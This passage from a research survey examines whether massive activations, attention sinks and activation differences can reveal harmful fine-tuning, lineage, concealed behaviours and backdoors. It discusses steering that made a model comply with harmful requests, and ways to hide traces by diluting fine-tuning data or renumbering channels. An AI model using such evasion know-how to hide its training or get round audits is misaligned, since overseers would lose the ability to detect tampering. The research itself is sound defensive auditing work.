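| 20 | 1.09 points | 0.21 points |

The difference is always in the predicted direction. But the comparison leaves out ranks 1 and 2, which contain the most extreme channels. In Gemma-2-2b, channel 334 ranks first for both biology and mathematics, so comparing these subjects could not show a difference at that rank.

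Channel 334 ranks so high because its value at the start token is about 2,044 in every example. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Gemma-2's start token produces huge values in certain channels even when it appears later in a text, so these values come from the token itself. At other tokens, channel 334 responds somewhat to the topic, with a value of 147 at "biology" and 116 at "about". But it is also 147 at "mathematics", so an auditor can't use its size to tell which subject the text is about.

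Better evidence for subject detectors comes from channels with much smaller values. Channel 2106 reaches about 43 at biological terms such as "ATP", and its variance is 80 on biology questions compared with 34 on mathematics questions. An activation of 43 is well above average but about 50 times smaller than the massive activation at the start token. Other channels in the biology ranking have no obvious connection to biology. Channel 1068 responds to words such as "the" and "to", and channel 535 reaches 932 at the start token but no more than about 15 at any other token in the examples.

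Zeroing a channel also can't separate the two views, because a model can depend on a constant value that carries no information, as LLaMA2-7B does on its massive activations. Roh and colleagues only set channels to zero, so even the largest accuracy losses they found don't show that the zeroed channels stored knowledge of the subject. Replacing each channel's value with its average over all subjects would be a fairer test.

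They also tried steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour. Steering only the selected channels raised accuracy by 3.09% on average, compared with 1.51% for steering all channels. Steering only the selected channels also made the model comply with 92% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for steering all channels and under 60% for steering random ones. But most of the channels steered in the harmful-request test were probably not extreme. They made up about 13% of all channels, or roughly 300, and the 300th channel in the biology ranking has an average size of 1.35, close to the overall average of 1.17.

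Both views can be right about different values. The artifact view fits the massive activations at the start token, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that their size varied largely independently of how well a model predicted text. The specialisation view fits moderately large values at later tokens. But even a perfect biology detector would show that the prompt was about biology, not that the model had been fine-tuned on it, because any general-purpose model has been trained on text about biology. Roh and colleagues also studied released models without comparing them to their base versions.

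### Attention sinks after harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that attention sinks record harmful fine-tuning. It studies services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If a customer mixes in harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the model stops refusing such requests. The paper looks for a trace of this change in individual attention heads.

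They first find the sink token k, which receives the most attention from other tokens over all heads. The sink value of head h on a text X is

α(h, X) = average attention that the other tokens give to token k in head h

They compute this for two sets of texts. One pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other pairs harmful requests with refusals. The sink divergence of a head is the difference:

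d(h) = α(h, harmful answers) − α(h, refusals)

If a head gives the sink an average of 0.50 of its attention for harmful answers and 0.45 for refusals, its divergence is +0.05. In the models examined, about half the heads had a positive divergence and half a negative one.

The number of positive heads grew with the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. In the run described in most detail, which used an existing defence called Lisa, the count rose from 553 with no harmful examples to 580 when 50% of the examples were harmful. The model also gave unsafe answers to more malicious requests, rising from 14.8% of them when 10% of the examples were harmful to 20.1% when 40% were.

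The model in this experiment, Llama3-8B-Instruct, has 1,024 heads, so the share with a positive divergence rose from 54% to about 57%. The run with no harmful examples is the only harmless control. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the count varies between random seeds, or between harmless tasks such as mathematics and news classification. Heads with a divergence near zero could easily change sign with a different sample of texts, so a change of 27 heads might be normal variation. Refusals also tend to be short and formulaic, which alone could affect how much attention the sink receives.

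The paper's causal evidence is hard to use because its accounts of the result conflict. Disabling the positive heads reduces harmful behaviour according to a heading and the summary, but increases it according to the description of the experiment.

They also built a defence that penalises positive divergence during fine-tuning:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over heads of max(0, d(h))

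When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the penalty lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 27.6% to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for Lisa, and accuracy on mathematics was about the same as with Lisa. The penalty works as a defence, but this does not prove that harmful training naturally leaves a trace in sinks, because the penalty uses both harmful answers and refusals at every step and so gives the model information about which answers to avoid. It also shifted more than 96% of heads towards negative divergence, so anyone who controls the fine-tuning can change this statistic deliberately.

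To apply sink divergence, an auditor would need the model's attention weights, a set of harmful answers and a set of refusals. Public datasets can supply the texts. The auditor would also need the model before fine-tuning and several harmlessly fine-tuned versions, because a count of 580 positive heads can't be interpreted without a comparison. The auditor could use the same harmful requests to measure the rate of unsafe answers directly. In these experiments, that rate changed far more clearly than the number of positive heads.

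### Using persistence to identify the base model

Because extreme activations change so little in fine-tuning, they might help identify the base model, which developers do not always disclose. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Knowing the parent would also give an auditor the right reference for measuring activation differences.

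Sun, Chen and colleagues noticed that the massive activations in both Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are in channel 2070, and suggested that Mixtral may have started from Mistral-7B. They did not test how often unrelated models share a channel.

Most dedicated lineage tests use statistics of the weights instead. The best-known case concerns Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), an anonymous group computed the standard deviation of each attention matrix in every layer and plotted one curve across the layers for each type of matrix. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen, but Huawei denied it.

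The Pangu result suggests that Pangu was derived from a Qwen model but does not settle the question. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the method does not reliably recognise related models, and Pangu's 0.927 is only slightly above the top of that range. Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu's reported 13 trillion training tokens as proof that the fingerprint survives very long training, but that argument assumes Pangu was derived from Qwen, which is disputed.

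Later tests combine several signals or remove what all models share. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares four statistics, including the curves that Yoon and colleagues used. They tested 15 released models against eight possible parents, which gave 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones. The tool identified the correct parent in all 13 related pairs and scored each of those pairs above every unrelated one, for an AUROC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance.

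The simplest of the four statistics is the cosine similarity between two models' weights. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so even in a space with billions of dimensions, a fine-tuned model's weights still point in nearly the same direction as the original's.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, show why a feature that all trained models share can't identify a parent. They multiply the input and output matrices of each feed-forward block. In nearly every model, training gives this product a large component along the identity matrix. A lineage test based on that component alone had an AUROC of 0.417, slightly worse than guessing. When they subtracted the component and compared what remained, the AUROC rose to 1.0 on two small benchmarks.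 This second test also distinguished descendants from models trained from scratch to imitate the parent's outputs. Among public models with LLaMA-2's architecture, it correctly classified three descendants and seven unrelated models.

Nearly every model of this kind has a massive activation, so its size resembles the shared component. Its position is more like the remainder because it seems to differ between independently trained models.

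Some lineage tests use activations, though not extreme ones. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the direction that separates their activations on requests they refuse from those on requests they accept. This method identified the right family for all 76 descendants of six base models. The directions of eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that two models may represent text similarly without sharing an origin.

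An auditor who can't access a model's internals can still test its lineage from its outputs. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ask a suspect model and a possible parent the same questions, sort the answers into fixed categories, and measure how often the categories match. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the test had an AUROC of 0.967. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 87.8% of related pairs.

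### Whether the outlier channels would be enough

None of these studies tests whether massive-activation channels alone can serve as a fingerprint, but a rough calculation suggests that they could. Suppose two unrelated models each have 4,096 channels, all equally likely to become extreme. If each model had one extreme channel, the probability that it would be the same channel in both is 1 in 4,096. If each had two, the probability that both would match is about 1 in 8.4 million.

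One shared channel is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. An auditor who compared a suspect model with 37 unrelated base models, the number in Bin Adil and Aamir's database, would find at least one false match about 1% of the time. A match on both channels 1415 and 2533 would be much stronger evidence that the model descends from LLaMA2-7B.

The calculation depends on the assumption that extreme channels are spread evenly and chosen independently in each model. McClendon and colleagues' three Pythia models had no large sink channels in common, which fits this assumption, but three models are far too few to establish it. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect differences between seeds. They fed random text to untrained models and found that each favoured particular next tokens, depending on its random starting weights. In a model with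 1.2 billion parameters, one seed favoured token 23062 and another token 20694. After training, traces of these preferences could still be used to tell apart models that differed only in their seed. Li, Tong and colleagues did not test whether the starting weights also determine which channels become extreme.

Shared massive-activation channels would identify only the family a suspect model belongs to. LLaMA2-7B, its chat version and LLaVA-1.5-7B all have massive activations in the same two channels, so we can't tell from the channels which of them is the suspect's immediate parent. Some models, especially those with gated attention, have no massive activations.

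Someone could also easily remove the fingerprint by renumbering the channels throughout the model, which wouldn't change its outputs. The massive activations would keep their sizes but have new channel numbers. Renumbering also defeats a direct comparison of weights, but it leaves the standard deviations of the attention matrices unchanged. If nobody has disguised the model, an auditor who can read activations but not weights could use the channels as a quick first check. To learn how far to trust a match, researchers would need to list the extreme channels in many independently trained models of the same width and count how often they coincide.

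## How narrow fine-tuning shows in activation differences on unrelated text

An auditor who knows which base model a fine-tuned model came from can run both on the same text and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. This activation difference can reveal much more about the fine-tuning than the size of a massive activation does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples concern one subject or behaviour. They could often recover the subject from activation differences on unrelated text.

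### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs the original and fine-tuned models and ordinary web text, but none of the fine-tuning data. They compute the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, then average over the texts at each position, which gives five vectors to interpret. Averaging largely cancels the differences that depend on the particular text and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text.

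They turn a vector into words with an existing technique, Patchscope. They give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats items in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They then replace the middle-layer hidden state at the question mark with the average difference, multiplied by a chosen factor. The model tends to continue the pattern with tokens related to the inserted vector. Because the prompt's own words can affect the result, they use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank highly for all three. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on false claims about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

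They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average difference to the hidden state of every token while the model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use about the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. When they ask for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to prefer cats offers "a cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they rejected. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, which also made them misbehave more generally. Six had been trained to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and the last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An AI grader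 judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant to the fine-tuning at the best of the five positions.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had learned. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and in some runs could also send prompts to both models. A comparison agent had only prompts and ordinary answers. Another AI model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a grade of 2 required the right topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

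| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation difference results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as more than twice the performance on the broad objective and over 30 times on the details. The second ratio is very sensitive to small changes because the comparison agent almost never succeeded, and success on just one of the 33 models would give a rate of 3%. In a single run with a weaker model, GPT-5-chat, the agents received a grade of at least 4 at rates of 60% and 6%, a ratio of ten.

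The subject of the fine-tuning was easier to identify than whether the training data was harmful. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably noticed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on harmful advice. An auditor who learned only that the fine-tuning concerned medicine would still have to check whether the advice was harmful.

### The direction of the difference carries the subject

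Minder and colleagues' method discards the size of the activation difference. They measure the typical length of the fine-tuned model's hidden states in the middle layer, leaving out the first three tokens because these often have "unnaturally high norms", which they attribute to attention sinks. They rescale each average difference to this typical length before using it in Patchscope or steering, and choose the final multiplier by checking which outputs are coherent. If fine-tuning had doubled the length of every difference without changing its direction, the results would be the same. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which adapts the method to search for backdoors, also rescales the difference.

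So the direction of the difference is enough to recover the subject of the fine-tuning. A greater length could show that fine-tuning changed the model a lot, but the length is only one number for each position, which isn't enough to tell a model that learned about cakes from one that learned about concrete.

Subtracting the base model's hidden states is also important. Minder and colleagues also applied Patchscope to each model's average hidden states without subtracting them. These produced far fewer relevant tokens than the differences did, even when they came from the fine-tuned model. One exception was a Gemma 3 1B model in which they had trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It had such a strong trace that its hidden states alone produced relevant tokens. In most cases, though, an auditor without the base model would miss the trace.

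The comparison can also use an earlier model than the one that was fine-tuned. For ten of the false-fact models, subtracting the hidden states of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they started from did not significantly change the agent's grades, even though the difference then included the effects of ordinary chat training too.

The first token (position 0) needs particular care because it is usually an attention sink with massive activations. If every text begins with the same start token, averaging over 10,000 texts gives the same activation difference at that position as a single text would, though this difference can still contain information about the fine-tuning.

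But results at position 0 can also be misleading. In Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope produced many programming tokens at the start token even with the base model's hidden states. This made the tokens seem more relevant than they were for a model fine-tuned on a false fact about code comments, and the main token results leave that fact out. The most informative position varied with the model and the false fact. The agent did about equally well with any one of the first few positions. Later positions, tested up to about the 128th token, generally contained less information. Minder and colleagues did not measure how much the extreme channels contributed to the differences.

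### How extreme channels distort comparisons

A single extreme channel can make unrelated hidden states look almost identical. Suppose two hidden states have 4,096 channels each, and one channel has a value of 2,000 in both. The other values are all 0.5 or −0.5, with unrelated signs. The products of these small values roughly cancel, so the cosine similarity is

2,000² ÷ (2,000² + 4,095 × 0.5²) = 4,000,000 ÷ 4,001,024 ≈ 0.9997

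Without the large channel, the similarity would be close to zero. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that, in general, as a value shared by two vectors grows, the vectors approach the same direction. It uses this to explain why outlier tokens from different images look alike. Similar distortions occur in language models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that 41% of GPT-2's variance is in one channel, and that two random sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.996 on average.

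Subtracting the base model removes the large value only if fine-tuning has left it exactly as it was. Suppose instead that the large value drifts by 1%, from 2,000 to 2,020, and that the other channels move by a meaningful vector of length 5. The cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states would still be above 0.99999. The activation difference would have a length of

√(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6

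The meaningful part accounts for only 6% of the activation difference's squared length, and its cosine similarity with the whole difference is 0.24. Averaging over more texts doesn't remove the drift if it is the same in all of them. Rescaling the whole difference doesn't help either, because it multiplies every channel by the same number.

The simplest remedy is to analyse position 0 and any tokens with massive activations separately from the other tokens. The Activation Difference Lens already analyses each of the five positions separately, so a distorted difference at the first token can't affect the results for the other four.

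Removing the sink tokens isn't always enough, because some channels are large at nearly every token. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends standardising each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, suppose the large channel has a standard deviation of 100 across texts and the others have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by these numbers reduces the drift from 20 to 0.2 and increases the length of the meaningful shift from 5 to 10, so the meaningful shift is now much larger than the drift.

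Standardising doesn't work at a fixed start token, where the standard deviation across texts is zero. That token should also be removed before calculating the statistics for other positions, because it would inflate the standard deviation of its extreme channels. Standardising also gives equal weight to channels that barely vary, so it can amplify noise. *All Bark and No Bite* also considers comparing the ranks of the channels instead of their values, which limits an extreme channel's effect to that of the top or bottom rank.

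Extreme channels can also spoil tools that researchers train on activations. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes an attempt to train sparse autoencoders on Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong. About 80% of the features were dead from the start, meaning they never became active. The cause was a single extreme channel. In a histogram of 300,000 hidden states, channel 296 of 1,024 ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10.

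An autoencoder is trained to reduce its squared error. A 1% error on a value of 3,500 adds 1,225 to that error, more than ignoring all the other 1,023 channels would add if each had a value of 1. Reducing the error therefore depends mostly on reproducing the outlier. Training worked normally once the activations were recorded after the next normalisation step, whose learned scale for channel 296 is close to zero. An auditor who didn't check for the outlier might have blamed the autoencoder, or concluded that the model had few features worth finding.

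### Overfitting and the effect of unrelated data

Minder and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to realistic training. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in every context, because the fine-tuning data contains no unrelated text on which this would raise the loss.

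They tested this by undoing the change along one direction. If h_ft and h_base are the hidden states of the fine-tuned and base models, and u is the average difference scaled to length one, they replaced h_ft with

h_ft − u × [u · (h_ft − h_base)]

This replaces the hidden state's value along u with the base model's and leaves every other direction unchanged. In all three models tested, predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, as expected under the overfitting explanation. In Gemma 3 1B they got slightly worse, but replacing the values along unrelated directions worsened them by a similar amount.

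If overfitting to a uniform dataset causes the trace, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents about a false fact. Even the smallest addition clearly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, steered answers were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered ones, although Qwen3 1.7B still produced some relevant tokens.

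Part of this effect may come from weaker learning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with only 4,000 web texts, but the model also believed the false facts less. The other two models lost less of their false beliefs. The models trained on harmful advice kept more of the trace when their training included unrelated conversations, and the agent still did better on them than the comparison agent did with 50 prompts. Their misaligned behaviour also persisted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise reports that adding chat data only partly removed such traces and made the activations of a cake-baking model look less natural.

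In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food or mention submarines in military contexts. To control for the strength of the learned behaviour, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions within each group showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviour with several methods, including activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

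Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that dilution reliably hides the trace. The two groups used different methods and mostly different behaviours, so matching the strength of the behaviour may not explain the whole disagreement. Szablewski and colleagues had too few usable steering results to repeat Minder and colleagues' steering test.

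How the models learned the behaviour had a more consistent effect. In some versions, Szablewski and colleagues built the behaviour into the data for preference training, one of the original stages of post-training, in which the model learns to favour some answers over others. The oracles identified the behaviour in these versions only 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained versions. They identified it 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The result suggests that the usual model organisms make auditing look easier than it is, although the models tested had only about 1 billion parameters.

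Ordinary post-training is even broader. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of the chat training. In Qwen3 1.7B, seven Chinese phrases at one position, such as "under the circumstance", counted as relevant, but the researchers could not tell whether the phrases were meaningful without the training data. Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with faint traces from which the agent could sometimes work out the subject.

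The method is therefore best suited to auditing a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, such as a customised version of an open-weight model. It is much less useful for finding one harmful theme in a developer's full post-training data, where failing to find a trace would not be good evidence of safety. Anyone who wanted to hide a narrow fine-tune could also try adding a few thousand web pages to the training data.

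Other comparisons between the two models may reveal what the average activation difference misses. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the scores each model gives to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which tokens appear most often in these lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data.

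They also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which further training had taught it to conceal. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which match beliefs about recipes and about a programming language. By their count, the tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. This is a generous measure, because an auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model believes recipes score higher when they contain it. But the method needs only the models' output scores, so an auditor could use it without measuring activations.

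### Reading the order of training

Activations can also contain information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each consisted of questions and answers about different famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. They then asked the model about each string, using a question it had not seen in training, and averaged the hidden states for each dataset.

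Along one direction, the six averages were in the exact order of training. To check whether this also held for individual names, the researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the channels. On names not used to train them, the probes distinguished the first dataset from the last with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for neighbouring datasets, at 62% for the last two and 52% for the first two, where guessing would give 50%.

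The direction mainly reflects how recently the model trained on the data. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained again on one of the earlier datasets, its average moved to the most recent end. Training longer on a dataset also moved its average toward that end. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still separated the first dataset from the last with about 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through all six mixed together, when the model had seen them all equally recently.

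Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether larger activations for recent data could explain the result, using a model they had fine-tuned on two datasets in sequence. At the last token of the question, hidden states for the more recent dataset were 4.5% longer on average. But at another token, the average length was 11.31 for both datasets, and the probes were still about 70% accurate.

A stricter test used probe training examples chosen so that the two datasets matched on six statistics, including the length of the hidden state and its largest value. Matching reduced accuracy more than randomly removing the same number of examples did, but only at about two of the last ten positions. The closest matching left few examples at some positions, sometimes fewer than 20, so those comparisons can't show much. Looser matching kept thousands of examples at most positions and supports the same conclusion,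 that activation size may contribute at a few tokens but doesn't account for the signal as a whole.

The signal is also unlikely to come from outlier dimensions. At the last token, the datasets did not separate along the two directions in which the hidden states varied most. The probes used a direction with little variance, which an auditor who looked only at the largest activations would miss.

The direction was similar in separate fine-tuning runs that used different names, which suggests that it may already exist in the pretrained model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the direction might be used to learn about the order of the pretraining data. An auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model on invented facts in a known order, find the direction, and see where older knowledge falls along it. Nobody has yet shown that this works for pretraining data, and it would be hard to separate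 when the model trained on a subject from how much it trained on it.

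## Abnormally large activations in backdoored image classifiers

The best evidence that extreme values can reveal a hidden behaviour comes from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker usually plants a backdoor in a classifier by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and labelling those images with a class of their choice, the target class. The trained network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class. Researchers at Penn State found that training on such data often leaves unusually large values in the network, and they used those values to detect and disable backdoors.

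### Why a trigger can produce large values

A classifier computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a cat, the picture still contains all the evidence for "cat". To make the classifier choose "dog", the trigger has to outweigh that evidence.

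Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, express this as an inequality. Let x be a clean cat picture, δ the small change that adds the trigger, and D the dog score minus the cat score. Suppose the trained network gives the intended answer for both versions of the picture, each time by more than some amount τ:

D(x) < −τ and D(x + δ) > τ

Adding the trigger must then raise D by more than 2τ. When δ is small, the rise is approximately δ · ∇D(x), where ∇D(x) lists how strongly D responds to each pixel value. Therefore

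δ · ∇D(x) > 2τ

As a hypothetical example, suppose τ is 5 and the trigger raises ten pixel values by 0.1 each. These changes total 1 and must raise D by more than 10, so D must rise by more than 10 per unit of change in those pixels. Ordinary dog and cat pictures must also differ by more than 10 in D, but if they differ by 0.2 in each of 3,072 pixel values, an average response of about 0.016 per unit is enough. The network must therefore be about 600 times more sensitive to the trigger's pixels.

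The example also suggests why the target class can reach an unusually large margin. Adding the trigger to a dog picture that already has a D of 5 raises D to about 15, and a class without a trigger gets no such boost.

The inequality concerns only the class scores, so training could satisfy it with a few very large activations inside the network or with many slightly raised ones. Large activations are possible because most of these networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and puts no upper limit on positive ones. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) write that the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, whereas real members of a class vary in appearance, angle and lighting. They argue that the network overfits to this repeated pattern, which raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

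### Searching for the class with the largest margin

MM-BD is a test for backdoors that needs the network's weights but no images. For each class c, it starts from 30 random images and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the margin. The statistic r(c) is the largest margin found:

r(c) = maximum over images x of [score of c − highest other score]

The researchers then fit a probability distribution to the statistics of all the classes except the one with the largest value, r_max. With K classes, they calculate

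p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where H(r_max) is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below r_max. If p is below 0.05, they conclude that the model has a backdoor and that the class with r_max is its target. With ten classes, r_max has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with up to five kinds of trigger, from a coloured patch to a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. They counted a detection only if the test also identified the right target class.

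| Dataset | Backdoored models detected, by trigger | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects, 10 classes) | 77–100% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects, 100 classes) | 90–100% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 90% | 0% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes) | 73–100% | 10% |

The threshold of 0.05 should flag only 5% of clean models. The rate was higher on CIFAR-10 partly because nine values are too few to fit a distribution accurately. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduced false positives from 11.3% to zero and detections from 91.3% to 82.3%. The method also worked on networks that recognise spoken commands, correctly classifying all ten clean and all ten backdoored models.

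These experiments compare clean and poisoned models with the same architecture, a control that most studies of massive activations lack. But a large margin can have other causes. The test flagged clean models when one class had far more training images than the others. It also flagged a clean model that had been deliberately trained to have a large margin for one class, with a p of about 10⁻¹¹, although the model's accuracy was a normal 91.4%. An auditor who finds an abnormal margin therefore has to rule out unbalanced data before concluding that someone planted a backdoor.

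### Disabling backdoors by capping activations

If a backdoor works through abnormally large activations, limiting them should disable it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, replaced each activation h with the smaller of h and an upper limit z, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They chose the limits using 50 clean images per class, by minimising

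average squared change in the class scores on clean images + λ × average maximum margin over all classes

The first term preserves the network's normal behaviour, and the second lowers the margins that a backdoor would inflate. They alternated between searching for the inputs with the largest margins and adjusting the limits. They also adjusted λ as they went to keep accuracy on the clean images above a chosen level, such as 95%. Their earlier method, from 2022, penalised high limits instead of large margins.

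The table shows how often the trigger caused the attacker's chosen answer in CIFAR-10 models, before and after clipping.

| Trigger | No clipping | 2022 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Warped image | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Different pattern for each image | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
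| Faint chessboard | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% |

In models without a backdoor, the 2023 method reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5%. Since the weights didn't change, the results show that most of these backdoors relied on activations larger than those needed to classify clean images.

The chessboard trigger is the exception, raising activations only slightly above their usual range. The effect of clipping also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Yet MM-BD had detected 87% to 90% of chessboard backdoors, so a large margin doesn't require extreme activations inside the network. For example, if 1,000 activations each rise by 0.01 and each has a weight of 1, they can add 10 to a class score. An auditor who looked only for extreme activations would probably miss such a backdoor.

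Clipping can also make clean models more accurate. Wang, Miller and Kesidis applied a similar method to a CIFAR-10 model trained on unbalanced data, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Accuracy rose from 73% to 81%. They attribute the gain to smaller margins, but accuracy still reached 80% without the margin term, so most of the gain must have come from fitting the clipping limits to a small, balanced set of images.

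### How reliable the margin test is

Most of the models in the 2022 experiments had strongly trained backdoors. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) retested MM-BD in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, using roughly the least poisoning that still made a trigger work about 90% of the time. Two of the three researchers had helped develop MM-BD.

On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected an average of 72% of backdoors across eight triggers that worked on pictures of every class except the target, but only 27% across eleven settings where the trigger was meant to work on pictures of one class. It never detected one kind of trigger that worked on 99.6% of pictures. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% for four of the triggers increased their average detection rate from 49% to about 83%. The size of the margin therefore depends on how heavily the attacker poisoned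 the data, and a backdoor can work almost perfectly without producing an abnormal margin.

Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to classes that are naturally easy to recognise. Every class gets some of its margin from its ordinary features, and only the target class gets more from the trigger, but an easily recognised class can still have a margin as large as the target's. The researchers therefore changed the search to penalise inputs whose activations point in a similar direction to those of clean pictures of the class, which required ten clean images per class. The change raised average detection from 72% to 85% and from 27% to 70%, and lowered false positives from 14% to 4%.

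Performance also depends on the architecture. For a simple patch trigger, the original test detected 68% of backdoors in a convolutional network called VGG-16 but only 42% in a vision transformer, which uses the same basic design as a language model. *ArcGen* (2025) compares detectors on classifiers with eight architectures, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. MM-BD's AUROC reached 0.94 for one architecture but was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for three others. Even the improved tests miss some backdoors, especially when the attacker knows how the tests work.

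### What would have to carry over to language models

MM-BD detects an abnormal class by comparing it with the others, but a language model that writes open-ended text has no short list of classes to compare. An auditor could treat each possible next token as a class, but this would be slow. MM-BD took about 27 seconds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At the same speed per class, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take nearly five days, and each token would probably take longer because language models are much larger than these classifiers. A harmful behaviour, such as inserting security flaws into code, can also appear in many different wordings, so there may be no single token with an abnormal margin.

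The search is also harder in language models. A program can change a pixel slightly and see whether the margin grows, but it can't change a token slightly because tokens are discrete. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main obstacles to using image methods on language models. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are over 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. A search can use weighted mixtures of tokens instead, but the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that it may end with small weights on every token, which matches no real text.

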